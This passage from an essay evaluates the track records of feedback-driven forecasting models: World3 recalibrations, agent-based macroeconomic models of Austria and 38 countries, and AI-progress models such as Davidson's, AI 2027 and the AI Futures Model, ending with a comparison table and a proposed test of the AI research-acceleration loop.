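For population, 0.02 means the simulated number was typically off by about 2 percent. For industrial output, food and pollution, the researchers compared yearly growth rates, because the model and the data use different units. A forecast of no change in food per person would score at least 1 by this measure, so all three versions do little or no better than that.

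Business as usual now fits the data slightly better than doubled resources, the reverse of Herrington's result. Both studies' results depend on the choice of substitutes for missing data and the weight given to each variable.

The recalibration improved the overall fit by 18 percent but made the fit worse for food and human welfare. Some of the new parameter values are also hard to believe. The share of people in the labour force rose from 75 to 102 percent, which is impossible. The time needed to develop land for cities and industry fell from ten years to about six months, and the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116. The new values probably compensate for errors elsewhere in the model, so a better fit to the past need not mean a better forecast.

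With the new values, resource depletion causes a collapse that begins between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing, because resources and pollution are the hardest sectors to compare with data. They also think the equations apply only while the variables are rising, since a collapse would change how society works. They note that human welfare began to fall after 2019 and the death rate rose in 2020, which is consistent with the model. But the COVID-19 pandemic is a more obvious cause, and World3 doesn't simulate pandemics.

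The January 2026 guest post *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* compares the recalibrated curve for industrial output with motor vehicle production and finds that vehicle production has not followed the predicted slump. One product is weak evidence about all of industry, but the recalibrated scenario predicts a large fall within a few years, so it is much easier to test than a prediction for some time before 2100.

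### Forecasting Austria with millions of agents

Forecasts of a national economy are easier to check, because new figures come out every quarter. Economists had long used agent-based models mainly to reproduce general patterns, such as booms followed by crashes. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a review of the field, traces the use of real data back to a 1974 model by Barbara Bergmann, which could reproduce American statistics from 1967 to 1970 after the fact.

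*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulated every person and firm in Austria, across 62 industries. Households spend part of their income on firms' products. Firms decide how much to produce based on the sales they expect, then hire workers and borrow from a bank. Wages become household income again, which completes a reinforcing loop. The simulated people and firms form their expectations by estimating a simple equation from past data. Most parameters came directly from national statistics, bank rules or tax rates, which left little opportunity to tune the model to the outcome.

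They compared its forecasts with those of several rivals:

- An autoregressive model predicts a variable from its own last value. For example, growth next quarter might be 0.3 percent plus 0.4 times growth this quarter. After a quarter with 1 percent growth, it predicts 0.7, then 0.58, then 0.53, and so on towards 0.5.
- A vector autoregression, or VAR, predicts several variables together, each from the last values of all of them. The version in this test had eight variables, including GDP, inflation, exports and interest rates, and therefore 64 coefficients linking them.
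- A vector error correction model is a VAR that also pulls the variables back towards their usual long-run relationships.
- A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, or DSGE, assumes that households and firms plan ahead. Central banks often use this kind.

Poledna and colleagues started the agent-based model from 39 different quarters between 2010 and 2019. They averaged 500 runs from each quarter to predict up to 12 quarters ahead, and measured the root-mean-square error, which penalises one large miss more than several small ones. For GDP, the agent-based model's errors tended to be substantially smaller than the VAR's, especially over longer horizons. But the differences were not statistically significant, so they claim only that their model can compete with the standard ones.

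The test could easily have missed a real advantage or disadvantage in the longer forecasts. It used 39 starting points, but three-year forecasts that begin one quarter apart cover almost the same events, and ten years contain only about three separate three-year periods.

The researchers also used later, revised figures, as is common in such comparisons. Austria's input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others, appear four to five years late, so a forecaster working in 2012 would not have had that year's table. The rival models also used revised figures but didn't need input-output tables, so the agent-based model probably gained more from the later data.

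Matching the accuracy of a DSGE model is also a modest achievement. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found such models no more accurate than simple statistical ones when forecasting more than one quarter ahead. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, reports that combining a DSGE model with a statistical one produces better forecasts than the DSGE model alone. Nobody forecasts the economy very well. The International Monetary Fund's year-ahead forecasts of growth in advanced economies have been off by about 1.3 percentage points on average.

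Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*. They applied the Austrian model and their own new model to 38 countries, with forecasts starting from 20 quarters between 2013 and 2017. The new model added a housing market and more realistic households, and let firms set higher production targets. Over three years, it predicted the economy better than the Austrian model in 33 of the 38 countries. Overall, it was also more accurate than an autoregressive model, by a highly significant margin.

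This is the strongest evidence so far that an agent-based model can forecast better than a simple competing model. Testing on 38 countries makes luck a less likely explanation, although their economies rise and fall together, so the results are not independent. Wiese and colleagues calibrated the model to data that ended before the test forecasts began. However, they chose which seven parameters to calibrate by which seemed to improve forecasts most. If that choice drew on the test years, the comparison would slightly favour their model. They also found that every model in their Austrian example predicted investment badly, and investment is central to many feedback loops.

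The model lets each firm adjust its plans to its own expected growth, and its prices to its own costs and demand. But in calibration, the best-fitting version for each of the 38 countries switched these three influences off, so firms followed forecasts for their industry or for prices in general. The model therefore forecast better than its rivals without some of the feedback that agent-based models are meant to capture. The influences may be weak, or they may simply not have mattered in the period the researchers used.

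The Austrian test covered a decade without a financial crash or a pandemic, when feedback through bankruptcy and lending was fairly weak. In *Forecasting economic crises*, Hommes and Poledna therefore turned to the Great Recession, the European debt crisis and COVID-19. They argue that economists usually solve DSGE models by approximating curved relationships near a steady state with straight lines, which suppresses the feedback loops that produce a crisis. An agent-based model does not need this simplification. Crises test feedback better than calm years do, but they are rare, and modelers already know how these three unfolded.

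Central banks have begun to use the method anyway. The Bank of Canada developed the Austrian model into CANVAS, which it uses to support its projections and examine alternative scenarios. In the bank's own tests, CANVAS also did about as well as a VAR and a DSGE model. In the model, Canada's inflation after the pandemic came first from input costs, then from expectations of further inflation, and finally from rising demand from other firms. This explanation is plausible, but the economists produced it after they knew that inflation had risen. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025) presents free software for running such models, which should make it easier for outsiders to repeat the tests.

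### The short record of AI models

With its original settings, Davidson's 2023 model forecast human-level AI in about 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. Within three years, updating the inputs moved the forecast about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s, with no change to the equations. This shows that the original inputs were too low, but it provides almost no evidence about the feedback loops, which were not yet supposed to be strong.

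Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s without simulating AI research. They extended the growth of computing power until it matched estimates for the human brain. If they turn out to be right, their simple method will have produced a more accurate forecast than Davidson's original settings did, and two decades earlier. But Hans Moravec used a similar method in 1988 and arrived at 2010, so a correct date could also be luck.

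*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it describes events almost month by month. The AI Futures Project checked its predictions for 2025 and judged that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure it later raised to about 75 percent. An event that the scenario placed two years after its start would happen after 37 months if the pace stayed at 65 percent, or after 32 months if it stayed at 75 percent.

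Publishing such a grade is good practice, but the authors chose both the predictions and the scoring method. The result should also be compared with a straight-line extrapolation of the same quantities. If the extrapolation would have come closer to the 2025 figures, the scenario added nothing for that year. Most of the acceleration in *AI 2027* comes in 2027, so a slow first year is only weak evidence against it. At first, a loop that starts late can look the same as one that is weaker than expected.

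The evidence from November 2026 bears more directly on the loop. In *AI 2027*, AI roughly doubles the pace of algorithmic progress at the leading company by the end of 2026. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's report on Anthropic, an uncertain estimate but fairly close to the scenario's. Yet in the same group's newer AI Futures Model, the chance of so large an effect was less than 4 percent.

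On this quantity, the cruder scenario came closer than the more careful model. One result isn't enough to tell which has the better equations. The model behind the scenario overstated how much AI helps research and left out the computing power needed for experiments, and these two errors may have cancelled out. But the comparison shows that fixing known faults in a model doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

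Modellers might hope to test their equations on earlier years instead, as Herrington did with World3. But as Kwa pointed out in his note for METR, AI did very little of the research before 2025. His equations show how small the effect on progress would have been. If AI could do a tenth of research tasks and α, the elasticity of research output with respect to labour, were 0.2, research would run faster by a factor of

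(1/0.9)^0.2 = 1.02

An increase of 2 percent is far too small to detect in the data, since published estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 2.5-fold to tenfold. A model with no feedback loop would fit those years equally well. At half of all tasks, the increase would be 15 percent, still small compared with that range. Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research are therefore more useful than a longer history of AI progress.

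### Comparing the three records

| | World3 | Agent-based economic models | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they predicted best | Levels of slow-moving quantities, such as population | GDP and other national totals | The approximate speed-up of AI research in late 2026 (*AI 2027*) |
| What they predicted badly | Recent changes in food per person and the death rate | Investment, in the Austrian example | Growth of computing power and algorithms (Davidson); the speed-up in late 2026 (AI Futures Model) |
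| Horizon | About 30 years | 3 months to 3 years | 1 to 3 years |
| Result against a simple rival | Mixed for population | No significant difference in Austria; better across 38 countries | No systematic comparison |
| Were the main loops active? | Growth yes, collapse no | Partly, in mostly calm years | Only just beginning |

The economic models have the best record, mainly because their builders could test them many times. World3 has the longest horizon, but its projections have matched events over a period when almost any smooth extrapolation would have done well. Thirty years of data agree closely with the levels it projected but provide almost no information about the collapse it projects.

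For AI, the most useful rival forecast would come from the same model with its feedback loop removed. The modeller could publish both forecasts in advance and see which is closer to the outcome. In METR's small model, with the values used earlier, removing the loop delays 99 percent automation by only about eight months, so even a correct prediction of that date would be little evidence for the loop. The AI Futures Model depends more on feedback, so its two forecasts should diverge sooner. The result would be evidence for the loop only if it fell clearly outside the range forecast without the loop.
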